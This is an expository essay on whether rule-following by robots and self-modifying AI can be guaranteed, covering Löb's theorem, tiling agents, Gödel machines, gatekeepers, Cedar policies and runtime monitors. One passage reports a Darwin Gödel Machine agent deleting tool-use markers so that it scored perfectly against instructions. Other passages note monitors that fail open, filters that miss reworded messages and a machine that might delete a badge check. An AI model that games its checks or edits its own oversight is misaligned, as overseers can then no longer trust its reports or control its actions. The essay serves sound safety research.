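Even if Lucas and Penrose are right about human minds, a robot with such a mind would not necessarily be easier to predict or more likely to obey, because being able to solve more problems guarantees neither.

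Non-recursive devices are harder to predict. An algorithm that could predict a device's response to every input would compute the same function as the device, so the device would be recursive. Any algorithm that tries to predict a non-recursive robot must therefore fail on infinitely many inputs, because a programmer could correct any finite number of failures with a table. By contrast, a forecaster who knows an ordinary deterministic robot's program and sensor readings can always work out its next thousand steps.

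Penrose saw this unpredictability as a possible advantage. He considered a universe in which a mathematical scheme fixes all of history. If the scheme were computable, he reasoned, people could calculate what they were about to do and then do something else, much as the two robots at the lift defeat the inspector's module. A non-computable scheme would prevent the calculation, although Penrose admitted he was uneasy about this solution.

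Calude and colleagues argue that such predictions can fail even if the laws of nature are computable. Each result that a computer can produce has a shortest time in which any of its programs produces it. To predict all its own results in advance, the computer would have to produce each one faster than that, which is impossible. They also report a remark by Gödel that a complete theory of human behaviour may exist, but "no mischievous person will learn it", since such a person would use it to act differently.

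Whether a robot obeys its rules is also a separate question. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin every second. The endless sequence of heads and tails is almost certainly non-recursive. Each program can print only one endless sequence, and the coin has zero chance of producing exactly that one. Because there are only countably many programs, the chance that any of them prints the coin's sequence is also zero. A robot that only displays the results obeys the drawer rule, but one that unlocks the drawer whenever the coin lands heads soon breaks it. Both robots are non-recursive and unpredictable, yet neither can solve any problem that an ordinary computer cannot.

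Greater problem-solving power helps when a rule demands a correct answer to a hard question. The robot guard in the railway example had to judge whether the engineer's controller could ever endanger the workers. With a halting oracle, the guard could judge every ordinary controller correctly. But the engineer might write a controller that consults the same oracle, and the guard could then fail again. Knowing the right choice also does not ensure that the guard makes it. A nurse who can see that a Gödel formula is true may still steal medicine. A lock that opens only for a badge restrains her equally, however her mind works.

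Lucas did not expect non-mechanical minds to be obedient. He thought a machine that became complex enough to act on its own account would cease to be "entirely predictable and entirely docile". He would no longer call it a machine, but changing the label would not make it easier for the hospital to inspect.

### Could anyone build such a device, and how would we know?

Hypercomputation means computing something that no Turing machine can compute. Quantum computers do not achieve it, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, if slowly. Theorists have described devices that would achieve it, but nobody has built one.

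One proposal uses a neural network with a weight of unlimited precision. Suppose the $n$th binary digit of the weight is 1 if the $n$th program stops and 0 if it runs forever. A network that could read any digit would solve the halting problem. But someone would first have to set the weight correctly, and the network would have to distinguish values that differ by less than any instrument could measure. The logician Martin Davis objected in 2004 that such devices produce non-computable answers only because their designers put non-computable numbers into them. Calude and colleagues similarly argue that chaotic motion is random in the usual mathematical model because the model starts from a position with infinitely many random digits.

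Another proposal relies on general relativity. In 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi described an observer who falls into a rotating black hole while a computer outside runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. In an idealised solution of Einstein's equations, any signal the computer ever sends reaches the observer within a finite time, so if none arrives by then, the program never stops. However, the computer would need unlimited memory and energy, and many physicists doubt that the required region inside a real black hole is stable. It is widely believed, but not proved, that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine.

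If a supplier did offer the hospital a halting oracle, no finite record of its behaviour could show that it was non-recursive. If the oracle had answered a million questions correctly, a Turing machine with those answers stored in a table would have given the same answers. More questions would need only a longer table. A finite record also couldn't show that the device was recursive, because its later answers might follow no algorithm.

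The record could show that the device is not a halting oracle, for example if the device reports that a program runs forever and the program stops the next day. But if the device correctly reports that a program runs forever, the hospital may never be able to confirm the answer. Evidence that the device was non-recursive would have to come from a physical theory of how it worked, and any guarantee that relied on its answers would also depend on that theory.

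## What happens when a robot reasons about its own rules or rewrites them?

A robot that can rewrite its program or build its own replacement has to judge whether the new program will obey the rules. A cautious robot would accept a new program only after proving it safe. But if the new program will act on proofs, the robot must also trust those proofs, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. In that case, the theorem limits what the robot can do as well as what people can prove about it.

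Researchers who study this problem prefer proofs to tests because small risks add up over many rewrites. The blog post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that the aim is to avoid a separate chance of disaster at each rewrite, not to achieve absolute safety. Suppose each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of introducing a dangerous change that tests miss. The chance of a thousand rewrites without such a change is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. A proof of safety can also be wrong, for example if an axiom is false, but that is a single risk for the whole series of rewrites.

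### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system can vouch for its own proofs only in a very limited way. Let $F$ be a formal system with enough arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ stand for the statement "$F$ proves $P$". We might expect $F$ to prove "if $F$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" for every $P$. Löb showed that $F$ proves this only when it already proves $P$ itself. With $\vdash$ for "proves",

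$$\text{if } F \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } F \vdash P.$$

A short proof uses Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose $F$ proves $\Box P \to P$ but does not prove $P$.
2. Add "not $P$" to $F$ as an axiom and call the new system $G$. $G$ is consistent, because a contradiction in $G$ would amount to a proof of $P$ in $F$.
3. $G$ proves both $\Box P \to P$ and "not $P$", so it proves that $F$ does not prove $P$.
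4. "$F$ does not prove $P$" is equivalent to "$G$ is consistent", and $G$ can prove this equivalence. So $G$ proves its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

Conversely, Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's. If $P$ is the statement $0 = 1$, then $\Box P \to P$ amounts to saying that $F$ is consistent. If $F$ could prove that, it would also prove $0 = 1$.

### A robot that must approve its successor

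*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) applies the theorem to machines that build other machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

Suppose the hospital robot acts only when $F$ proves that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same policy. It cannot simply work out what the successor would do in every situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that if it could, the successor would not be any smarter than its parent. The parent needs a general argument:

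- The successor acts only if $F$ proves that the action is safe.
- Whatever $F$ proves to be safe is safe.
- Therefore everything the successor does is safe.

The parent can establish the first premise by reading the successor's program. The second is the statement

$$\forall a\ \bigl(\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \to \text{Safe}(a)\bigr).$$

If $F$ proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would prove $\text{Safe}(a)$ for every action $a$, including unlocking the medicine drawer for a thief. A sound $F$ therefore cannot prove it, and the parent has to reject a successor that may be safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. It stops the robot from improving itself in this way but does not make it dangerous. The parent can still approve a successor on other grounds, for example because its program contains no unlock instruction.

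The parent can also trust a weaker system than its own. Let $F_0$ be Peano arithmetic together with axioms about the hospital, and let $F_1$ be $F_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $F_0$ proves to be safe is safe. $F_2$ adds the same axiom about $F_1$, and so on. A robot that reasons in $F_5$ can approve a successor that reasons in $F_4$, which can approve one that reasons in $F_3$, and so on down to $F_0$. The robot at $F_0$ cannot use this argument to approve a successor. The blog post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes this loss of mathematical strength at each step as undesirable. Starting from a stronger system makes the chain longer, but it still ends. The hospital's engineers could start a new chain whenever one ran out, provided they were willing to trust the stronger axioms themselves.

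### Too little trust and too much

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss a method by Benja Fallenstein that avoids the descent. All the robots reason in the same formal system, which includes an unspecified whole number $K$. A robot approves an action if it can prove that the action leads to no violation within the next $K$ steps. A special axiom provides the trust: if the system proves a statement about $K$, and $K$ is greater than zero, then the statement is true of $K - 1$.

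Suppose a robot uses one step to hand over to a successor. The successor acts only if it has a proof that the next $K$ steps are safe, so by the special axiom its parent can conclude that the next $K - 1$ steps are safe. Adding the handover gives $K$ safe steps, which is what the parent had to prove. If $K$ is zero, there is nothing to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

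An engineer outside the chain can prove that the special axiom is true for every value of $K$, by showing that it holds for zero and that if it holds for one value, it holds for the next. The drawer therefore stays locked for any number of steps, and so forever. No robot in the chain can prove this, because the robots' axioms don't rule out that $K$ is zero.

The method suits safety rules because a violation always happens after a finite number of steps. It does not establish that a robot will eventually deliver a dose, and attempts to give robots more trust in their successors can go wrong for that kind of rule. Suppose a robot may do anything from which it can prove that the dose will eventually arrive. It considers waiting and leaving the delivery to its successor, which will also act only on such a proof. If the robot trusts these proofs completely, it concludes that the dose will arrive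 and that it may wait. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody delivers the dose. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), study both problems in machines with two parts. One part suggests actions by any method, and the other allows an action only if it can prove that the action meets the goal. The blog post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a MIRI workshop, reports that the known solutions handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. But it calls them "by no means satisfactory" and says that their success on the standard examples makes it harder to see what is wrong with them.

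### Probabilities in place of proofs

A robot might avoid the obstacle by being very confident in its successor's reasoning without claiming to have proved it sound. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduces Paul Christiano's version of this approach, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Christiano and colleagues proved in 2013 that such a system can represent its own probabilities accurately to within any margin of error, though not exactly. Their proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no algorithm for finding them. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of Gödel's obstacles carry over to early systems of this type.

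One open problem they listed was how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet settled. An earlier proposal had attractive properties, but William Sawin and Abram Demski had proved that no algorithm could even approximate it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI gave an algorithm that meets many of the requirements.

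The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. A contract on a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. The algorithm sets new prices each day, and the traders are programs that run in polynomial time. The prices must prevent any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a certain kind of statement always turned out to be true but its contracts sold for 60 cents, a trader could keep buying them at a profit. The algorithm therefore has to raise its prices, often long before anyone proves the statements.

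Such an algorithm has a form of trust in its future self. Roughly, in the long run, it gives a statement a probability of at least about 90 per cent on the assumption that it will later give that statement more than 90 per cent. It also becomes almost certain that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even if that length grows very rapidly from day to day.

The robot described earlier unlocks the drawer if it finds a proof of $0 = 1$ from its axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the algorithm will eventually assign a probability close to 1 to the drawer staying shut for the next million nights. But the axioms cannot prove that the drawer stays shut forever, so the probability of that statement settles at a value below 1.

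Most of logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to run a robot. Its self-trust covers later stages of the same algorithm, not a successor with a different design. A robot that accepts each successor with 99.9 per cent confidence may also face the accumulating risk that proofs were meant to avoid, unless its mistakes tend to occur together.

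In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examine when agents preserve their properties over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch results showing this for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. Such an agent may accept a small risk of breaking a rule if the benefit is large enough, so these results do not guarantee that the robot will obey.

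### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Part of the program deals with the outside world, while another part searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the running costs, what the machine knows about its environment, its own initial program, and a utility $u$, which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It installs a new program when it proves that

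$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{continue with the present program}).$$

A machine that does not make a change can keep searching for other improvements, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better change is not worthwhile. So if the axioms are true, every change the machine makes is an improvement by its own measure, even a change to the part that searches for proofs.

Whether the machine keeps the hospital's drawer rule depends on $u$. If $u$ rewards each delivered dose and ignores the rule, the machine might prove that deleting the badge test saves time, and delete it. The machine must also ignore any improvement it cannot prove. If a new version would accept later changes based on proofs, the machine generally has to show that those changes will be good too, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Useful proofs about complicated programs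 are hard to find, and a real environment rarely comes with a complete set of axioms.

### Testing instead of proving

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, drops the requirement of proof. It consists of coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit software, and the software they edit includes their own code. The language model itself does not change. The system repeats three steps:

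1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies a record of its failures and rewrites its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps agents with mediocre scores, because a later improvement may build on one of them. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started producing several solutions and choosing among them. The system improved less without the archive, or when the agent that made the changes stayed fixed.

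These scores measure success at programming, not obedience. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have run software tests they had not run. The agents' code recorded a special marker whenever an agent used a tool, and a checking program looked for the markers. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. It could do this because part of the checking mechanism was in code it could rewrite. The researchers were able to discover the removal because the system recorded each change.

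Gumbau Mezquita shows that repeated testing can, in principle, miss a violation in every version of a program. Suppose the inspector gives version $t$ the tests numbered 0 to $t$. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of versions in which version $t$ answers all of those tests correctly but would answer every later test wrongly. Its first failure is on test $t+1$, which the inspector gives only to the next version, and that version answers it correctly. Gumbau Mezquita does not claim that such a series is likely to arise by accident.

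### Will the rule survive the next rewrite?

Gumbau Mezquita's main result about self-modification concerns whether an inspector can tell in advance if a program that is safe today will still be safe after its next rewrite. He represents the rewriting by an update rule $\Phi$, an algorithm that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. He assumes that what the new version does depends only on what the old one does, not on how the old one is written. He also assumes that the update makes at least one safe program, $q$, unsafe, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe both before and after the update.

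He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its status, safe or unsafe, stays the same after the update. As he says, this is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping one's status. Like the proof of Rice's theorem, his proof uses a program that silently simulates a Turing machine $M$ on an input $w$ and behaves like $q$ if the simulation stops. If $M$ stops, the program is safe today and unsafe tomorrow. Otherwise it never answers, so it is unsafe on both days.

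He then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program will stay safe after the update, even if we know that it is safe today. This does not follow. An update rule that replaces every program with the same unsafe one meets all his assumptions. Under that rule, an inspector who knows that a program is safe today also knows that it will be unsafe tomorrow. The difficulty in the proof is in determining whether the program is safe to begin with.

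A different example supports a version of his conclusion. Suppose today's robot simulates $M$ on $w$ and lights a green lamp if the simulation stops. It has no instruction that unlocks the drawer, so it obeys the drawer rule. Tonight's update will replace "light the green lamp" with "unlock the drawer". Tomorrow's robot will then obey the rule if and only if $M$ never stops on $w$, so no algorithm can decide for every robot certified today whether it will still be safe after this update.

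Gumbau Mezquita also claims that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he describes as narrow rather than general. He draws this claim about each individual program from a result about all programs. Suppose a robot changes the greeting on its display every night, counting up from "Day 1", and its update program never touches the code for the lock. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a short argument shows that every version obeys the drawer rule. His theorem could still apply to the update rule, because the rule could break other programs, but that wouldn't create any doubt about this robot.

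A fixed program can still produce a wide range of behavior. A universal Turing machine can run any program, even though its rule table never changes. Similarly, a robot that learns can run the same learning program throughout its life while its stored data changes.

### Updates that must carry a proof

Now suppose the robot may install a new version of itself only with a proof that the new version will obey the drawer rule and will install later versions only under the same condition. A small checker that nothing can bypass or alter examines each proof. If the first version meets both requirements and the proof system is sound, then the second version meets them too, and by the same reasoning so does every later one. Like the cautious robot, the checker rejects any update without a valid proof.

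Gumbau Mezquita considers such proofs but objects that checking each version again comes with "no general guarantee of correctness". A sound checker does provide that guarantee, although the robot must give up safe improvements that it cannot prove safe. He also writes that a series of certificates "never composes into a single certificate of persistence". That is true if each certificate covers only what the present version does, but in this design each certificate also covers the conditions for installing the next version, which links the certificates.

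*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working system of this kind. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and its users can change how it works while it runs. Each change must come with a proof that it is a conservative extension, which here means that it may add new behaviour but must preserve what already worked. Lean's kernel, a small proof-checking program, verifies the proof before the change takes effect.

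In most programming languages, "apply 2 to 3 and 4" makes no sense, because 2 is not a function. Amin's system accepted a change that makes this expression multiply the numbers and return 24, while adding 1 and 2 still gives 3. It refused a change that would have doubled every numerical answer, for which no valid proof exists. An extension of an extension is still an extension, so the interpreter can keep its original behaviour while gaining new behaviour through any number of approved changes. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only an unchanging system can have such a guarantee.

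A conservative extension can still be unsafe. If the hospital robot used to report an error when someone entered a blank badge number, an update that unlocked the drawer instead might count as new behaviour and so be allowed. To prevent this, the hospital would have to require proof that the updated robot obeys the drawer rule. Amin also leaves open which combinations of system and checker can work.

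Amin's system can change the conditions for approving updates, but only with the approval of a similar gate one level up. Löb's theorem implies that a robot cannot prove that everything a new checker accepts is true if the new checker uses the same formal system as the old one. It can often prove the weaker claim that the new checker accepts only valid proofs in that system. An engineer who trusts the formal system can then conclude that the later versions are safe, although the robot cannot. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hoped for more than this, a machine that would evaluate a new version of itself by its consequences, as it would any other action, without a special rule for changes to itself.

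A fixed checker also answers Gumbau Mezquita's argument against having one general AI system supervise another, and a third supervise the supervisor. He thinks any supervisor capable enough will itself be general and self-modifying, so its reliability will be just as uncertain, and adding more supervisors never removes the doubt. But checking a finished proof takes much less ability than designing the program or finding the proof. A small program that doesn't modify itself can do it, so the chain of supervisors can end there.

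Checking takes time, and he warns that it is dangerous for a new version to start work before the check is finished. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the old version at work until the new one has passed. This slows improvement but doesn't interrupt deliveries.

For some rules, the robot doesn't need to prove anything about its updates. Suppose a separate circuit opens the medicine drawer only when a badge is in the reader, and the robot can't change the circuit or force the lock. Then no rewrite of the robot's program can make it break the drawer rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply once designers restrict the permitted changes, though this would somewhat limit the system's ability to improve itself. The circuit can't enforce the delivery rule, however, because the next rewrite may produce a robot that never leaves the pharmacy.

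## Which guarantees can still be given, and on what conditions?

The circuit on the medicine drawer doesn't have to evaluate the robot's program, because it can keep the drawer locked until it detects a badge. Most other guarantees also depend on being able to withhold permission. The undecidability theorems rule out a verifier that approves every compliant program and no others, but a hospital can reject a program because nobody can tell whether it is safe.

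### What a gatekeeper has to admit

Pérez-Acle worked out how much a gatekeeper with this freedom can promise. Let $P$ be the set of all programs that obey the rule, and let $O$ be those that the gatekeeper must admit. For a hospital, $O$ might be the compliant programs that its suppliers actually write. The gatekeeper then needs to admit a set $A$ with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

It makes no difference which other compliant programs $A$ contains.

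According to his admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always gives a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set $A$ fits between $O$ and $P$. A gatekeeper that may keep a program waiting forever, instead of rejecting it, needs only a semi-decidable set. To prove one direction, suppose such a set exists. The gatekeeper can then run the algorithm for that set and admit whatever the algorithm accepts. For the other direction, the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set.

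If the gatekeeper must admit every compliant program, then $O = P$, so $A$ must also equal $P$. For the drawer rule, $P$ is not even semi-decidable, so neither kind of gatekeeper exists. Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Fred Schneider had already described this case in 2006. Pérez-Acle adds the gap between what a gatekeeper must admit and what it may admit.

Suppose the hospital's suppliers agree that their programs will unlock the drawer only through one standard routine. The routine tests for a badge immediately before unlocking, and the rest of the program can enter it only at the beginning. If programs cannot alter their own code, $A$ can be the set of programs with no unlock instruction outside that routine, and an inspector can check whether a program is in $A$ by reading its text. Some programs in $A$ are useless, such as one that only drives in circles, but the hospital doesn't have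 to buy them. $A$ also leaves out some compliant programs, such as one with a stray unlock instruction that never runs, but the supplier can delete the instruction and resubmit the program.

The method fails if the hospital promises too much, for example to admit every compliant program of the form "simulate $M$ on $w$, and unlock the drawer if the simulation stops". To keep this promise without admitting any violators, a gatekeeper would have to confirm that $M$ never stops on $w$ in every case where that is true, which no algorithm can do.

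Pérez-Acle also advises people who write rules to require something a program visibly does, such as sending a start-up report before the robot first moves. But requiring a report doesn't prevent a forbidden action, such as opening a drawer. For prohibitions, he leaves two options, which are to accept a list that omits some compliant programs or to enforce the rule while the program runs.

### A language without general loops

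Another way to get a checkable list is to make people write it in a language that cannot express every computation. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a language, which Amazon Web Services uses for rules about who may do what. A hospital could write a Cedar rule that permits a nurse to unlock a drawer if it belongs to her ward.

Cedar refuses every request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. The rules have no side effects and no general loops, so the program that applies them always finishes and gives the same answer to the same request.

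Because the language is limited, the rules themselves can also be analyzed. A tool translates two sets of rules into a logical formula that is true of any request that one set allows and the other refuses. A solver then searches for such a request. Cutler and colleagues designed the language so that the translation is sound and complete, and so that whether such a request exists is decidable. In their tests, encoding and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

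In one of their examples, a to-do list application has one rule that lets every user create lists and see the ones they own, and another that stops interns from creating lists. A programmer tries to merge the two rules into one. The analysis finds an intern who could see his own lists under the old rules but no longer can, because the new condition applies to seeing lists as well as creating them. Adding one more condition corrects the mistake.

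Rice's theorem does not apply because Cedar rules cannot simulate an arbitrary Turing machine. The analysis also solves an easier problem than the permissions problem Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied, since it considers one request at a time rather than every sequence of changes. It would therefore not detect that a visitor could first edit the staff records and then pass as a nurse.

The proofs also do not apply directly to the software. Cutler and colleagues proved Cedar's main properties for a model written in the proof assistant Lean, while the product is a separate program written in Rust. They ran large numbers of random tests to check that the two agree.

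Even when the default is to refuse, an error can allow an action that should be refused. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, for example because it refers to missing data. Ignoring a faulty permission results in a refusal, but ignoring a faulty prohibition can let through an action it was meant to block. Cedar includes a checker that finds most such errors in advance. A hospital could also put the badge test inside the rule that grants permission, so that an error would leave the drawer shut.

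### Programs that come with a proof

Suppliers who need a general-purpose language can send a proof with each program. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called this proof-carrying code. They wanted the kernel, the core of an operating system, to run code from untrusted sources. The kernel publishes a safety policy, each program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or produced the proof.

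Necula and Lee tried this with packet filters, small programs that select network messages. Each proof took one to three milliseconds to check and was checked only once. The filters then ran without further checks, and faster than filters made with the alternatives they were compared against. Necula and Lee said the main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

In the admission theorem's terms, the gatekeeper admits the programs for which a proof exists, and these form a semi-decidable set. As in the advice about the railway controller, the supplier does the search that might never end, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof it produces.

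Linux uses a related method for eBPF programs, which extend its kernel. As Pérez-Acle notes, a verifier in the kernel tries to find a safety proof itself and rejects the program if it can't. Programmers don't have to write a proof, but they may have to rewrite a safe program until the verifier accepts it.

### Checking actions instead of programs

A runtime monitor checks each action just before it takes effect and blocks any that would break the rule, so enforcing the rule does not require predicting what the program will do in the future.

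Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules monitors of this kind can enforce. He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to commit a violation. They have three limitations:

- A monitor sees only the present run. It cannot enforce a rule that compares several possible runs, such as the confidentiality rule for the corridor display.
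- A monitor doesn't know what comes next. It cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
- A monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps. It therefore cannot enforce a rule that only an endless run can break.

The rules that remain are all safety rules. Schneider describes the monitors for them as simple automata. One of his examples forbids a program to send a message after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything and, when the program reads a file, moves permanently to a second state that blocks all sending. *ToolGuardian* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. It can block network access after an agent has read sensitive local data, even if the agent has permission for each action separately.

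Some safety rules cannot be enforced in this way. For the safety rule "Deliver every dose within twenty minutes", a monitor can report a late dose but cannot prevent one, because it can neither stop time from passing nor deliver the medicine itself. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's account, and in later work they distinguished actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

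A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor can enforce this rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. A gate that must decide immediately can't enforce it, because if it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a program that was about to confirm. The hospital would face the same choice with a rule that the robot must eventually record every dose it removes.

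Some rules require a monitor to count, such as a limit on how many tablets the robot may hand out to one patient in a day. Ray shows that when a monitor has two counters that can go down as well as up, it is undecidable whether a rule is trivial, for instance because it never blocks anything. Limits like the one on tablets need only counters that go up, and with those an algorithm can decide whether a rule is trivial.

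### Why the source of the decisions does not matter

Suppose a gate controls every action relevant to a safety rule, and blocking an action never breaks that rule. The record of the robot's actions starts with no violations, and the gate allows an action only if the record would still contain none afterwards. By induction, the record never contains a violation.

This argument does not depend on where the proposed actions come from, so Ray requires a sound gate to work for every possible stream of proposals. The guarantee holds whether the proposals come from a control program that simulates a Turing machine, a neural network that nobody can interpret, or a device with a halting oracle.

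The gate must meet three conditions, which *Science of Security Historical Perspective* traces to James Anderson's work of 1972. It must get control at every relevant event, block any event that would violate the policy, and be impossible to tamper with. A gate that checks electronic unlock commands offers no protection if the robot's arm can force the drawer open.

The gate must also detect violations. A circuit can detect whether a badge is in the reader, but deciding whether a message contains a patient's private details requires judgement. If a learned classifier makes that judgement, the gate will miss some violations and block some harmless messages. Ray uses a classical result in statistics to show that, for any given information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of wrongful blocks. Combining classifiers that all use the same information does not lower this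 limit.

Engineers can calibrate the classifier on labelled examples to limit the average rate of missed violations, but meeting a strict limit may require blocking everything. This guarantee also depends on violations in service resembling those in the examples. They may not if the robot rewords a message after a refusal or an attacker disguises it. Ray therefore separates these statistical certificates from guarantees about exact conditions.

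### When refusing is not safe

In Ray's model, a blocked action has no external effect, so blocking never adds a violation. Ray points out that the model leaves out delays, repeated attempts and other consequences of blocking. These omissions hardly matter for the drawer rule, because a drawer that stays shut dispenses no medicine. Keeping it shut still delays the patient's dose, but the rule does not cover delays.

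A moving robot is different because blocking a command doesn't stop it. If the gate instead brakes a robot travelling at two metres a second, the robot may hit something before it stops, or it may stop in front of a fire exit. The designer has to find a fallback action that is safe in the robot's current situation, and keep the robot out of situations where that action would be unsafe.

The designer must also decide what happens when the gate fails. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), simple gates check the tool calls of AI agents. If a gate crashes, the system allows the call, so that faults in the gates do not block legitimate work. That may suit a booking system, but on the medicine drawer, a thief could exploit it by making the gate crash.

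### A proof for a robot that brakes

Braking in front of a fixed obstacle is simple enough to prove safe by hand. Suppose the robot drives straight towards a wall at speed $v$, and the wall is at distance $d$. The robot can brake at a rate $b$ and accelerate at a rate of at most $A$. Its controller makes a new decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It may always brake, and it may stay where it is once it has stopped. It may accelerate only if

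$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left(\varepsilon v+\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2\right).$$

To derive this condition, consider the worst case. The controller chooses to accelerate just before it should have braked, and cannot change its decision for $\varepsilon$ seconds. In that time the robot travels

$$\varepsilon v + \frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2$$

and reaches the speed $v + A\varepsilon$. Braking from a speed $u$ takes $u/b$ seconds at an average speed of $u/2$, so the stopping distance is $u^2/2b$. The robot therefore needs a further

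$$\frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{A}{b}\left(\varepsilon v + \frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2\right).$$

Adding the two distances gives the right-hand side of the condition.

Let $v = 2$ metres per second, $b = 2$ and $A = 1$ metres per second squared, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ seconds. The robot travels 0.205 metres while it accelerates to 2.1 metres per second. It then needs $2.1^2/4 = 1.1025$ metres to stop, for a total of 1.3075 metres. If the robot started accelerating 1.30 metres from the wall, it could hit the wall at about 0.17 metres per second.

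This covers one decision, but a guarantee must cover every decision the robot will ever make. The proof uses the robot's margin, which is the distance left over if it brakes now:

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The robot starts at rest some distance from the wall, so its margin is positive. While it stands still, the margin stays the same. While it brakes for $t$ seconds, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance both shrink by $vt - bt^2/2$, so the margin does not change. While it accelerates, the margin falls, but the condition ensures it is still positive after $\varepsilon$ seconds. The margin is therefore always positive, and since $d$ is at least as large as $m$, the robot never reaches the wall.

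The proof doesn't predict the robot's path or limit how long it runs. It also doesn't specify how the controller chooses between braking and accelerating when both are allowed, so a neural network could make that choice.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved this result and several stronger ones in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with continuous motion. Their robot drives along curves, and their proofs hold for all speeds, rates and delays within the stated bounds. To simplify the arithmetic, they apply the condition to the larger of the east–west and north–south distances. This is cautious, because the robot in the example, for which the formula gives 1.31 metres, may have to brake up to 1.85 metres from an obstacle diagonally ahead.

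A robot needs more room around moving obstacles. The guarantee must also define which collisions count as the robot's fault, because a person can run into even a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues prove a separate theorem for each of several definitions of fault. The table shows three of these theorems applied to the robot above, for a person who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second, takes half a second to react and can slow down at 3 metres per second squared.

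| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | Distance needed before accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a fixed obstacle | 1.31 m |
| Passive safety | It is never moving when a collision happens | 3.03 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others enough room to stop | 4.16 m |

The extra distance for passive safety is the person's top speed multiplied by the time the robot needs to stop, which is 1.15 seconds here. Passive safety still allows the robot to stop in the path of someone who can no longer avoid it. Passive friendly safety rules that out by adding the person's reaction and stopping distances.

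A robot that needed three metres of free space would often be stuck in a hospital corridor. If it slows to half a metre per second near people, it needs only 0.75 metres for passive safety and can keep working. Under further assumptions, Mitsch and colleagues also prove that a robot can meet their safety conditions and still reach a goal and get through a crossing, so the conditions don't ensure safety merely by preventing it from moving.

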